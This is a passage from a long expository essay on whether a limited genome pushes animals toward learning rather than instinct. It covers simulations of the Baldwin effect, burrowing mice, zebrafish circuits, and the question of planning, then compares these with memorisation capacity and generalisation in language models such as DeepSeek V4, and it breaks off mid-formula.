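The simulation started with 1,000 animals. On average, a quarter of their genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were learnable. Each animal had 1,000 trials, and on each trial it set its learnable connections at random. If it hit on the right combination, it kept it. An animal that succeeded on trial *g* had a fitness of

w = 1 + 19(1 − g/1,000),

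and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. An animal born with all 20 connections right scored 20. The number of combinations doubles with each learnable gene, so average fitness falls as follows for animals with no wrong genes:

| Learnable genes | Combinations to try | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |

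Learning lets natural selection favour animals whose genes are only partly correct. Without learning, an animal with 15 of the 20 connections right gets no reward for them, and simulated evolution never solved the problem. With learning, an animal with 15 correct genes and five learnable ones nearly always finds the solution and can pass the 15 correct genes to its offspring. About three of the first 1,000 simulated animals would be expected to have no wrong genes, which was enough to start the process.

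Selection is weak near the top of the hill, however, because replacing the last learnable gene with a correct one raises fitness by only 0.2%. In the original simulation, the wrong genes disappeared but many of the learnable ones stayed. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that this result shows only that selection favours learning, and that a simulation has to run until the learnable genes have also disappeared to show that learned behaviour becomes innate.

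Fontanari and Santos therefore repeated the simulation many times and followed each population until it settled. With Hinton and Nowlan's settings, the correct gene took over at all 20 places in 16.7% of the runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. In the rest, a learnable or wrong gene took over at one or more places, and without mutation no later generation could replace it. They estimate that without learning, evolution would have reached the fully innate solution in about one in 10 million runs.

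Selection replaces learning with instinct most readily when learning is possible but slow. With very few trials, learning succeeded too rarely to help. With very many, animals with several learnable genes did almost as well as those born with the answer, so the innate solution again became less likely to evolve. According to Fontanari and Santos, the best number for 20 genes was about 256 trials, well below the 1,000 in the original model.

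This matters for the genomic bottleneck because it suggests that selection does not push only towards learning. Hinton and Nowlan distinguish the Baldwin effect from the familiar argument that animals learn because some things are unpredictable. In their simulation the solution is predictable, and learning can serve as a scaffold that evolution later removes. The simulation also leaves out genome size. A learnable gene takes up as much space as a correct one, so learning saves no room. Hinton and Nowlan admit that the effect is of little interest if evolution usually has gradual routes to a solution, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that structures useless until complete exist in nature. But the fly results suggest that learning can speed up innate change even where evolution has gradual routes.

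Learned behaviour becomes innate only if having to learn it is a disadvantage, as an experiment with artificial networks illustrates. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved networks that trained briefly by gradient descent before being scored. Each offspring inherited its parent's weights from before that training, with small random changes, so the inheritance was not Lamarckian. On a task of matching items to their attributes, an unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

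The evolved networks were no better at the task before training, and in a second task, balancing a pole, they did as badly as untrained ones. This makes sense because selection depended only on the final score. Mistakes made while learning did not count against the networks, so there was no selection pressure to make the skill innate. The genome was also the full, uncompressed set of weights, and it still produced fast learners. The evidence is limited to small networks and two tasks, and the journal's assessment calls it incomplete.

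### When it is best not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated exactly when an agent should learn and when it should rely on innate behaviour in a simple gambling problem. The agent has a lifetime of *T* turns, and on each turn it chooses between two options. The safe option always pays nothing. The risky option has an average payoff that differs from life to life and is unknown to the agent. Across lives, these averages follow a bell curve centred on −1, with a standard deviation σₚ that measures how much the environment varies. Individual payoffs also scatter around the life's average, and the more they scatter, the more turns the agent needs to find out whether the risky option is worth choosing.

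An agent that tries the risky option *n* times and then settles on whichever option looks better can expect to earn

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)].

The first term is the average loss from exploring. In the second, μ is the true average payoff in that life, μ̂ is the agent's estimate of it, and P(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the agent keeps the risky option. E means the average over all lives. The agent should explore only if some value of *n* makes the total positive, since it can always earn zero by sticking to the safe option.

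The simplest case is one in which payoffs don't scatter, so a single try reveals everything. With σₚ = 1, the risky option is better in 16% of lives, and knowing when to take it is worth 0.083 per turn on average. With σₚ = 0.5, it is better in only 2% of lives, and the knowledge is worth 0.004 per turn. The expected earnings from learning are then:

| Variation between lives | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
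|---|---|---|---|
| σₚ = 0.5 | −0.96 | −0.58 | +3.2 |
| σₚ = 1 | −0.25 | +7.2 | +82 |

More variation between lives and a longer life both favour learning, while a harder task favours innate behaviour. If the agent needed ten tries to find out the truth, it would expect to lose 2.5 even with σₚ = 1 and 100 turns. Lange and Sprekeler highlight this case because it differs from the usual reason for instinct. The agent would benefit from adapting, since the best choice differs between lives, but it can't learn quickly enough to use the answer. They conclude that evolution should hard-code behaviour that is too complex to learn in the time available, as well as behaviour that always works.

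They then tested whether recurrent networks would find these strategies through training, without being given the formula. The networks' weights changed only in the outer loop, across lives. Within a life, a network received its last action and payoff as input and could learn only by storing what happened in its activity, which carried over from one turn to the next. Depending on the settings, the trained networks either explored and adapted or always took the safe option, and the boundary between these strategies shifted with lifetime much as the theory predicts.

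Near the boundary, the result depended on chance. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for lives of 100 turns, under settings that slightly favoured learning. Some networks learned to explore, while others never tried the risky option. A population can evidently settle on innate behaviour even when learning would serve it better, because each strategy is a local optimum to which the population returns after small changes.

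A second task put the agent in a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward again and again. Those trained for longer lives searched for the middle one, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the largest. Agents did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one they had trained for, even if it was longer.

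Every network in the gambling experiments had the same number of weights, yet changing the environment or the lifespan was enough to switch the networks' policy from innate to learned and back. A bottleneck is therefore not necessary for learning. The researchers did not vary the bottleneck, so the experiments don't show whether it would also favour learning.

### Separating the two causes

An experiment could settle that question by varying genome capacity and environmental change independently. Most existing work has varied only one of them. Shuvaev and colleagues changed genome size but kept the task the same. Barabási and colleagues also varied genome size, but always tested learning on unfamiliar characters.

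The maze figures used earlier indicate where a difference might appear. A stored path takes 1,000 bits and a learner takes 5,000. Suppose researchers evolve one set of animals with room for 100,000 bits and another with room for 10,000, in three kinds of world. If the bottleneck matters, they should find this pattern:

| Maze in each generation | Large genome | Small genome |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same one | Innate | Innate |
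| One of fifty that keep recurring | Innate | Learned |
| A new one every time | Learned | Learned |

Variation between lives and a shortage of room in the genome predict different results only in the middle row. Fifty paths take 50,000 bits, which fit in the large genome but not in the small one, so an animal with the large genome could inherit all of them, along with a way to recognise which maze it was in. If learning evolves there just as readily with the large genome as with the small one, variation between lives is enough to explain it, and the shortage of room adds nothing. Comparing only a constant world with an endlessly novel one could not distinguish the two explanations.

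A fair test would have to score the animals over their whole lives, including early mistakes, because scoring only the start or only the end would decide the outcome in advance. The animals would need brains of the same size, so that a small genome did not also mean less memory. The populations would also need enough generations to fill a large genome with useful paths. Otherwise learning might evolve simply because it was quicker to find, as seems to have happened in the flies. An animal that inherits fifty paths can look as capable as one that learns them, but researchers could tell them apart by putting both in a new maze, where the stored paths would be useless.

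## What animal brains show

If a shortage of room in the genome pushes animals towards learning, species should rely on learning more when their wiring far exceeds what their genomes can hold. This shortfall grows from worm to fly to mouse to human, the four animals compared earlier, and reliance on learning seems to grow in the same order. Insects live mostly by innate behaviour, and one fly's brain has largely the same wiring as another's. Mammals have a large cortex that experience reshapes throughout life. Humans also have a very long childhood, and Zador calls them an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal.

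### Brain size, lifespan and parents

The ranking is weak evidence, because the shortfall is nearly the same thing as brain size. All mammals have roughly the same amount of functional DNA, so a mammal's shortfall depends almost entirely on how many synapses it has. Other traits that come with a big brain therefore increase with the shortfall too. Large-brained mammals have more connections in which to store what they learn. They also tend to live longer and to be looked after by their parents for longer, and both favour learning however much room the genome has.

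Some mammals also break the pattern. A horse's brain is a few hundred times heavier than a rat's, so the gap between its wiring and its genome is much wider. Yet a foal walks within hours of birth, while a newborn rat is blind and can barely crawl. Foals are born on open ground and may have to run from predators almost immediately, whereas rat pups stay hidden in a nest. Walking is only one skill, and horses go on to learn a great deal. But how soon an animal needs a skill seems to matter more than the size of that gap.

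A better test would compare animals with similar brains but different genome sizes. If the genome's capacity were the deciding factor, fish and amphibians with very long genomes should learn less than relatives with similar brains and smaller genomes. But most of the extra DNA probably carries no instructions, so these animals may have no more usable capacity than their relatives. The test would need an estimate of functional DNA for each species and a measure of learning that is fair to animals as different as lungfish and salamanders.

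Learning may also have caused the genome's shortfall rather than resulted from it, if brains grew large because animals benefited from storing more of what they learned. The genome's limited capacity would still matter, because it would restrict what a large brain could be used for.

### A worm that learns

The worm *C. elegans* is a counterexample to the idea that animals learn only because their genomes are too small. Its genome is more than large enough to list its neural connections, yet it still learns. Worms seek out temperatures at which they have fed well and avoid those at which they have starved. Worms that eat a harmful strain of bacteria learn within hours to avoid its smell.

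Since worms differ little in their wiring, a worm probably learns by changing the strength of its existing connections. Its genome can't record which bacteria will be harmful in the patch of rotting fruit where it happens to live, and a larger genome couldn't either.

The worm does not refute the weaker claim that a shortage of room in the genome makes animals rely more on learning. But worms, flies and mammals all learn. If their common ancestor did too, learning is far older than any large brain, and the shortage can only have expanded an ability animals already had.

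### Inherited burrows

The burrows of deer mice suggest that complicated behaviour is not hard to inherit. If so, the genomic bottleneck would push animals towards learning less strongly. Most deer mouse species dig short, simple burrows or none. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel.

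Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, measured wild burrows at eight sites across the south-eastern United States. The burrows averaged 181 centimetres in length, with no significant difference between sites, although those in silty soil were shallower. They then put laboratory mice that had never dug before into enclosures with 700 kilograms of packed sand. After 46 hours they removed each mouse and filled its burrow with foam to make a cast. The laboratory burrows were much shorter than wild ones, perhaps because the mice had only two nights to dig, but the oldfield mice still dug escape tunnels and the deer mice, a closely related species, did not.

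The fostering experiments described earlier showed that the young do not learn the design from their parents. In Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), *Evolution and genetics of precocious burrowing behavior in Peromyscus mice*, some oldfield mice dug burrows at 17 days old, about a week before weaning and 10 days before deer mice began. By 19 days they were making small versions of the adult design.

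Weber and colleagues crossed the two species to look for the genes behind the difference. The first generation of hybrids dug like oldfield mice. The researchers then mated these hybrids with deer mice and tested 272 of the offspring. The length of the entrance tunnel varied continuously among them, and 46% dug an escape tunnel. Some dug a long entrance tunnel without an escape tunnel, and others dug a short one with an escape tunnel, so the two features can be inherited separately. Three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and each copy from the oldfield mouse added about 3 centimetres. A fourth region affected whether the mouse dug an escape tunnel.

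The three length regions explained about 15% of the variation among these mice. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) gives an estimate of about 24% for all genetic influences together, so the three regions would account for more than half of the genetic share. Other genes with smaller effects probably contribute too.

Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) followed up one of these regions in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*. They bred deer mice that carried a stretch of 12 million bases from the oldfield mouse, less than 0.5% of the genome. These mice dug burrows averaging 13.6 centimetres long, compared with 11.0 for their siblings without it. The researchers also filmed mice digging in a transparent tube. Both species used the same six digging movements, but the oldfield mice spent more time digging and more often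 used a powerful kick with both hind legs that throws loose sand backwards. This kick made up 30% of their digging movements, compared with about 3% for deer mice. The transferred DNA raised the share of kicks from 4.2% to 7.6% but did not affect how long the mice spent digging.

So evolution lengthened the burrow partly by changing how often mice use a movement that both species already had. Such a change could take very little information. But crosses reveal only the differences between two species, so they can't measure how much DNA is needed for what both share, such as the digging movements themselves. Hoekstra and Robinson also caution that there is probably no gene "for burrowing", since most genes have several functions. Still, the findings suggest that once an animal can dig, selection can add an elaborate new burrow design using little of the genome.

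Some stable differences between populations are not innate. Hoekstra and Robinson describe island and mainland deer mice that differ in aggression in the wild, but the difference disappeared when researchers raised the offspring of both in the same laboratory.

### Fish that develop without neural activity

A mouse that digs correctly at its first attempt may still have needed earlier brain activity to tune its circuits. Neurons fire before birth, and many neuroscientists believe this activity helps organise the brain. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) tested this idea in zebrafish, which can swim and see within days of fertilisation. This is the fish experiment that Lachi and colleagues cited.

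A young zebrafish turns and swims to follow a pattern moving beneath it. In a stream, this response keeps the fish in place. At six days old, fish raised in total darkness turned the correct way 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.7% for fish raised normally, so visual experience made almost no difference to their accuracy.

They then kept other fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the electrical spikes neurons use to signal, from 36 hours after fertilisation until day six, while the visual and swimming circuits formed. In the first hour after the researchers washed out the drug, the fish turned the correct way 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day, compared with 96% for untreated fish.

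The fish most likely improved gradually because the drug took time to clear, not because they were quickly learning what they had missed. The researchers kept them in the dark while they recovered, which limited their visual experience, and recorded activity across the brain as it returned. Neurons that respond to one direction of movement did so as soon as they became active, and their preference did not sharpen over the following hours. Normally raised fish that had spent just one hour in the drug regained their responses in the same way, though faster.

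The treatment left the fish with hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, and they swam less than half as often as normal fish. It blocked spikes, but neurons could still release small amounts of neurotransmitter spontaneously and exchange slower chemical signals, and the researchers think these processes are probably essential. The experiment therefore shows that development can build a working circuit without spikes, but it doesn't show that development can do so without any communication between cells.

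The zebrafish also has a small brain, with about 100,000 neurons in the larva. Even if each neuron made 1,000 synapses, listing them all would take about 1.7 billion bits, and the zebrafish genome of roughly 1.4 billion bases can hold 2.8 billion. The list might just fit, so the fish can't show how much innate skill survives when a brain's wiring takes far more information to specify than its genome can hold. The nearest evidence from mammals comes from mouse embryos in which geneticists stopped all neurons from releasing neurotransmitter. The embryos' brains looked normal, from the overall layout down to the fine structure, but the mice die at birth, so nobody could test their behaviour.

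### Learning from scratch or specialised systems

Researchers disagree about what a mammal's genome uses its limited space for. Some think it mainly encodes general learning machinery and some innate drives to steer it. Others think it encodes many specialised systems, each already prepared for a task such as recognising faces or acquiring language.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, defends the first view in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026). He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume initially produces signals that help its owner no more than random ones would. This portion includes the cortex and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum at the back, which makes up about 10%. The remaining parts, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, work from birth and supply drives and reflexes.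 Jacob Cannell takes a similar position, calling the brain a "universal learning machine" whose innate parts are a learning system, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

Byrnes does not think the cortex is a blank slate, because the genome still has to specify the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Learning from scratch can also produce behaviour that looks innate. He imagines a bird that inherits the ability to recognise a good song but not the ability to sing one. Every bird of the species would arrive at much the same song by trial and error, without copying a parent. The burrowing mice could likewise, in principle, inherit a preference for a certain kind of tunnel and work out how to dig it without copying their parents. Mice already dig miniature burrows at 19 days old, which leaves little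 time for practice but doesn't rule it out.

One of Byrnes's arguments is that the cortex looks broadly alike throughout, although it handles sight, hearing, movement and language. A single learning method could produce all these abilities from different inputs, much as one type of artificial network can learn to generate text, images or music. Zador, who puts more weight on innate behaviour, also notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring. But regions with similar large-scale wiring could still differ in details that prepare them for their tasks.

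Cannell, like many supporters of a general learning system, cites an experiment in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region came to process sight instead, though not quite as well as the normal visual region. This is strong evidence that input helps to determine what a piece of cortex does. But Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert think the visual signals took over a region that its usual inputs had left unused, which does not show how the region would have developed undisturbed. They point to studies in which closing one eye of a kitten disrupted its visual cortex, while closing both left the cortex remarkably normal. Similarly, in the part of the mouse brain that processes smell, blocking one input rearranged the wiring, while blocking every input left it largely unchanged.

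Byrnes also cites circuits that seem to be wired partly at random. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, each of which combines a few incoming signals. Flies have similar cells, called Kenyon cells, in the region where they form memories of smells, and the connections of these cells differ even between genetically identical flies. If nobody can predict which cell will carry which combination of signals, the genome can't specify how the next layer of cells should respond to them, so that layer has to learn.

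This argument is stronger than the one from genome size alone. A genome of less than a gigabyte can't list the connections of 50 billion cells, but the cells could still be useful before any learning. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed genomes, for example, built digit recognisers that worked without training. Random wiring is a greater obstacle to innate skill, but Lachi and colleagues' randomly drawn networks could also perform tasks from the start. Byrnes says only that the wiring is random on a small scale, so broad patterns could still carry some innate skill.

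Supporters of specialised systems include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker. One of their strongest cases is face recognition, which Zador describes as a skill with an innate scaffold. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Humans and other primates also have a patch of cortex that responds selectively to faces, and people who lose it never fully recover the ability to process faces. Zador suggests that language areas may work similarly, with the genome supplying a structure that lets children learn any language quickly.

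These facts fit both views to some extent. Damage to a region would destroy a skill whether it was learned or innate. The face region might form in the same place in everyone because the same kinds of visual signals arrive there. A newborn's interest in faces could come from a simple brainstem circuit that makes the infant look at them, giving the cortex many examples to learn from. It is harder to explain why the loss is permanent if the cortex is a general learner, since another region ought to be able to take over.

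Evidence from newborns could settle part of the dispute, but it is hard to interpret. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music seem to produce the same response. Even a real skill seen at three months may not be innate, because by then an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience. Researchers must also identify the part of the brain that produces the behaviour. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex does not control movement of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually begins to do so over the following year and beyond.

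Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert recorded mainly from the fish's midbrain and hindbrain, which in mammals belong to the part of the brain that Byrnes thinks is innate. Harringmeyer and colleagues suspect that the hind-leg kick depends on circuits in the spinal cord. So neither experiment contradicts him. To refute him directly, an experiment would have to show that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum controls a useful behaviour before the animal has had any chance to learn it.

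Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes a middle position, in which evolution built many highly specific training signals that teach different parts of the cortex what the animal needs to know. The learning machinery itself would be general. This could save space in a small genome, because a signal that rewards a good song may take fewer bits to encode than instructions for singing one.

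If Byrnes is right, most of a mammal's brain is what we would expect from the compression argument, a large structure that a short description can build and that learns its content from experience. But his view doesn't show that limited space in the genome produced this structure. The cortex might learn from scratch because what it learns differs from one life to the next.

### Where planning pays

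Planning needs a separate explanation, and Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, attribute its evolution to how far animals can see. Vertebrates began moving onto land about 380 million years ago, and because light travels much further through air than through water, they could see about a hundred times further. A fish may have about a second to react to a predator, while an animal on land can often see the predator early enough to consider several ways to escape.

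The researchers tested the idea in a simulation. A prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. A predator that moved 1.5 times as fast on average chased it 75% of the time and otherwise moved at random. A planning prey imagined possible moves and the predator's responses before each step. It considered up to 5,000 future states, and at that maximum it could look about six moves ahead. A prey with habits picked a complete route from those that had previously brought the planner to safety, favouring routes that had worked before. It then followed that route to the end, whatever the predator did.

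In the water-like version, the grid was open and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. In the land-like version, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked its view. The researchers generated 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter, measured by entropy. The table shows each level as the approximate share of squares with an obstacle.

| Habitat | Squares with an obstacle | Did planning beat habit? |
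|---|---|---|
| Open water, short sight | None | No, at any visual range |
| Open land (entropy 0.0–0.3) | Up to 5% | No |
| Patchy land (entropy 0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | Yes |
| Dense land (entropy 0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | No |

In open water, planners survived more often the further they could see, but so did animals with habits. The safest routes ran along the edges of the grid no matter where the predator started, so a memorised route was good enough. Dense clutter left few routes to choose from. In patchy terrain, the best route depended on what the predator did, and planners hid behind obstacles or lured the predator the wrong way. The planners also needed to see far. When they could see only one, three or five squares in patchy terrain, they did no better than animals with habits and unlimited sight.

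Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with natural habitats by measuring the gaps between obstacles. Planning had a clear advantage over habit in grids that resembled land, but no significant advantage in grids that resembled coral reefs, salt marshes, or coastal water with small patches of seagrass. Planning helped most in grids that resembled savanna, with open ground and cover close together. Prey that planned only when entering and crossing open areas, and followed habits in enclosed ones, survived about as often as prey that always planned. Rats also seem to plan only in some places. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, the neurons that represent places become active in sequence, as if the rat were looking ahead along the path.

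The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of planning. The prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, and only the prey could plan. The habits were also unusually rigid. A real animal might follow a simple rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator", which responds to the predator without comparing possible futures. Mugan and MacIver did not test such a rule, so their results do not show that patchy terrain favours planning over every compact innate behaviour.

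The simulated animals had no genomes, so limited genome size can't explain why planning worked in some habitats and failed in others. A genome could easily hold a table of moves for a single habitat. The grid has 225 squares, so there are about 50,000 combinations of predator and prey positions, and storing a two-bit move for each would take about 100,000 bits. Tables for a thousand such habitats would take 100 million bits, more than Yudkowsky's estimate for all of the brain's wiring. As with the mazes, limited genome size would therefore matter only if the same habitats kept recurring.

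The two explanations also predict planning in different animals. If genome size were decisive, planning should be most common in animals whose brain wiring most exceeds what their genome can specify. Mugan and MacIver's explanation predicts it in animals with good eyesight. Among invertebrates, the best evidence of planning comes from jumping spiders and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, and both see far more sharply than most of their relatives. A jumping spider's brain is tiny, so its wiring must exceed what its genome can specify by far less than any mammal's does.

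Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also need a large or fast brain, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps an animal looks ahead. Mammals and birds, which are warm-blooded, can process signals faster than reptiles. On this account, brain size matters because it provides computing power, not because a large brain is too big for the genome to describe. Some fish are also exceptions, such as groupers and moray eels that hunt together.

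## Whether gradient descent passes through a comparable bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues emphasise that the rules for building an animal's brain must fit through the genomic bottleneck in every generation. Gradient descent has no generations or DNA, so whether it faces a similar limit depends on which part of AI training corresponds to the genome. There are four plausible candidates.

Published figures for recent language models are enough to measure each one. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, released two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights and trained on 32 trillion tokens.

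### Four candidates for the genome

A network's weights, like a genome, hold the results of a long optimization process. But a genome has to build a brain whose wiring would take about 570,000 times more information to list than the genome can carry. The weights already are the network's wiring, so they pass through no such bottleneck, as Hubinger and colleagues observed. The weights could still have limited room for the information in the training data, but that limit is relative to the data rather than the wiring.

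Another candidate is the code that sets up the network and trains it. Yudkowsky estimates that 7.5 megabytes of the genome describe the brain's wiring, and Byrnes thinks those megabytes hold the same kinds of things that AI engineers put in their code, such as learning rules and a way to calculate rewards. A comment in *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* makes the same comparison, pointing out that a small code repository can produce terabytes of trained weights.

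Suppose the training code takes up one megabyte. At 4 bits per weight, the precision DeepSeek uses for a large part of the model, V4-Pro's weights take up 800 gigabytes, or 800,000 times as much. That is close to the human ratio, but we can infer little about learned optimizers from the resemblance. A short program can produce a capable network only by learning from data, and this one does so because engineers wrote gradient descent into it. That doesn't settle what gradient descent then finds. The code also doesn't have to be short, since engineers could add gigabytes of hand-written knowledge if that made the model better.

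In a third comparison, Zador suggested that supervised learning, the usual way of training networks, could just as well be called "supervised evolution". On this view, training combines the roles of evolution and lifetime learning. In animals, the genome lies between these two processes, but AI training has no equivalent because the same weights carry over from each step to the next.

Shuvaev and colleagues had to add a bottleneck, and they hypothesised that it would, under some conditions, extract the most useful features of the wiring. Developers of large language models do not normally add one, but they might if, for example, they trained one model across many distant computers whose connections were too slow to exchange anything but compressed updates.

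The last candidate is again the weights, but with the context window as the lifetime. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, a million tokens for both V4 models. Each conversation starts from the same weights, and the model picks up information as it reads, then loses it when the conversation ends, much as an animal's memories die with it. Trained networks can also adapt to new tasks within the context window, which is called in-context learning. This makes the comparison the closest to evolution's outer and inner loops.

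A human genome, however, is tiny compared with what a brain can store in a lifetime, while a language model's weights are far larger than its context window, the equivalent of a lifetime's experience. A million-token context would compress to about half a megabyte, and V4-Pro's weights take up more than a million times as much space. If a language model learns to learn from its context, the reason is therefore unlikely to be a shortage of room for inherited knowledge. Each document differs from the last, and the same kind of variation between lives can select for learning in animals.

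| What plays the genome | What it produces or meets | Relative sizes for V4-Pro | Is it a narrow channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The working network | Equal | No |
| Training code | The trained weights | 1 to 800,000, if the code is a megabyte | Yes, but engineers write it |
| Nothing, since training replaces both evolution and lifetime learning | The trained network | No separate store | No |
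| Weights | One context window | More than a million to 1 | No |

### How much training text the weights can hold

The weights could still create a bottleneck if they cannot hold all the training data, which depends partly on how much information one weight can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a network can only memorise them.

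The researchers measured how much a trained network had stored by calculating how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the network's help than without it. As they added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average across networks only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

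Other estimates are lower. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial facts and measured a capacity of 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. With only 100 exposures, the capacity was about 1 bit per weight, according to a review of this work in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from the literature.

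Two features of the V4 models might reduce their capacity. One is their mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this design lowers capacity by a factor of 1.3. The other is their 4-bit precision. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding weights to 8 bits after training did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. This figure is probably too low for V4, because DeepSeek trained the models to work at 4-bit precision instead of rounding the weights afterwards.

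The calculation also requires the size of the training text. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token. Plain text takes closer to 32 bits per token, so their figure is roughly its size after very good compression. At 3.7 bits per token, each V4 model learned from about 15 terabytes of text. The table shows this amount divided by the amount the weights could store.

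| Capacity per weight | V4-Pro: text ÷ capacity | V4-Flash: text ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits | 21 | 117 |
| 2 bits | 39 | 210 |
| 0.7 bits | 110 | 600 |

V4-Pro could therefore hold at most about a twentieth of its training text, and V4-Flash less than a hundredth. Both shortfalls are much smaller than the human factor of 570,000.

However, the human ratio divides the brain's wiring by the genome, while the one for V4 divides experience by the weights. The matching ratio for evolution would divide our ancestors' experience by the genome. As a very crude estimate, suppose each animal contributed a single bit, for whether it left offspring. With 10,000 animals in each of 100 million generations, that makes 10¹² bits, or about 160 times what the human genome can hold. Larger populations would raise the ratio, and so would counting only functional DNA. Evolution and training therefore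 both had to summarise far more experience than they could store. The big difference is that the genome then has to build a brain whose wiring contains much more information than the genome does.

A shortage of storage can push a network to find general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text instead of random strings, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then improved on text they had not seen. The researchers suggest that a network unable to store each example separately has to share information between examples. Zador expects the small genome to have a similar effect on brains. But the shared information may be spelling, grammar or the rules of addition, none of which requires the network to contain a learner or a planner. The same objection applies to the compression argument in animals.

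### Preferring simple solutions without a shortage of room

Evolution and gradient descent might favour simple solutions even with unlimited storage, because simple solutions can be easier to find by chance. Suppose one body plan needs 50 particular bases and another needs 60, and all the other bases can be anything. The first plan is then 4¹⁰, or about a million, times more common among random genomes. Doubling the length of every genome doesn't change this ratio, because both plans gain the same number of free bases. Random mutation would therefore produce the simpler plan much more often, even before selection acts on either.

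A network with a single unit shows a similar effect. The unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. There are also 16 ways to assign an output to each of the four possible input pairs, and the two simplest give the same output for every pair. If all 16 were equally likely, these two would come up 12.5% of the time, but 59% of the settings (16 of 27) produce one of them.

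According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), large networks also have a built-in bias toward simple functions, strong enough to offset the far greater number of complicated ones. If so, gradient descent starts from a random point among settings that mostly produce simple functions, and tends to end up with one of the simpler functions that fit the data.

The effect depends on the network's design. If a network is a grid of numbers that transforms a list of inputs into a list of outputs, each grid computes a different function. No function has more settings than any other, so a random choice doesn't favour simple ones. The preference for simple functions appears when many settings produce the same behaviour, as in the two-input unit.

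Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether networks find general rules only when they lack the capacity to memorise. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained each network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the other half. They also trained networks on random answers to measure how much they could memorise, which was about 0.785 bits per weight.

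With 113 hours, listing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits, so a network would need about 55,000 weights to memorise them. Networks somewhat larger than such estimates could have memorised the answers, yet they learned to solve the unseen problems without delay. Only still larger networks consistently fitted the training problems first and learned the general method later, a delay called grokking.

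Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. The time a network needed to memorise random answers followed the formula

T ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f) passes through the data,

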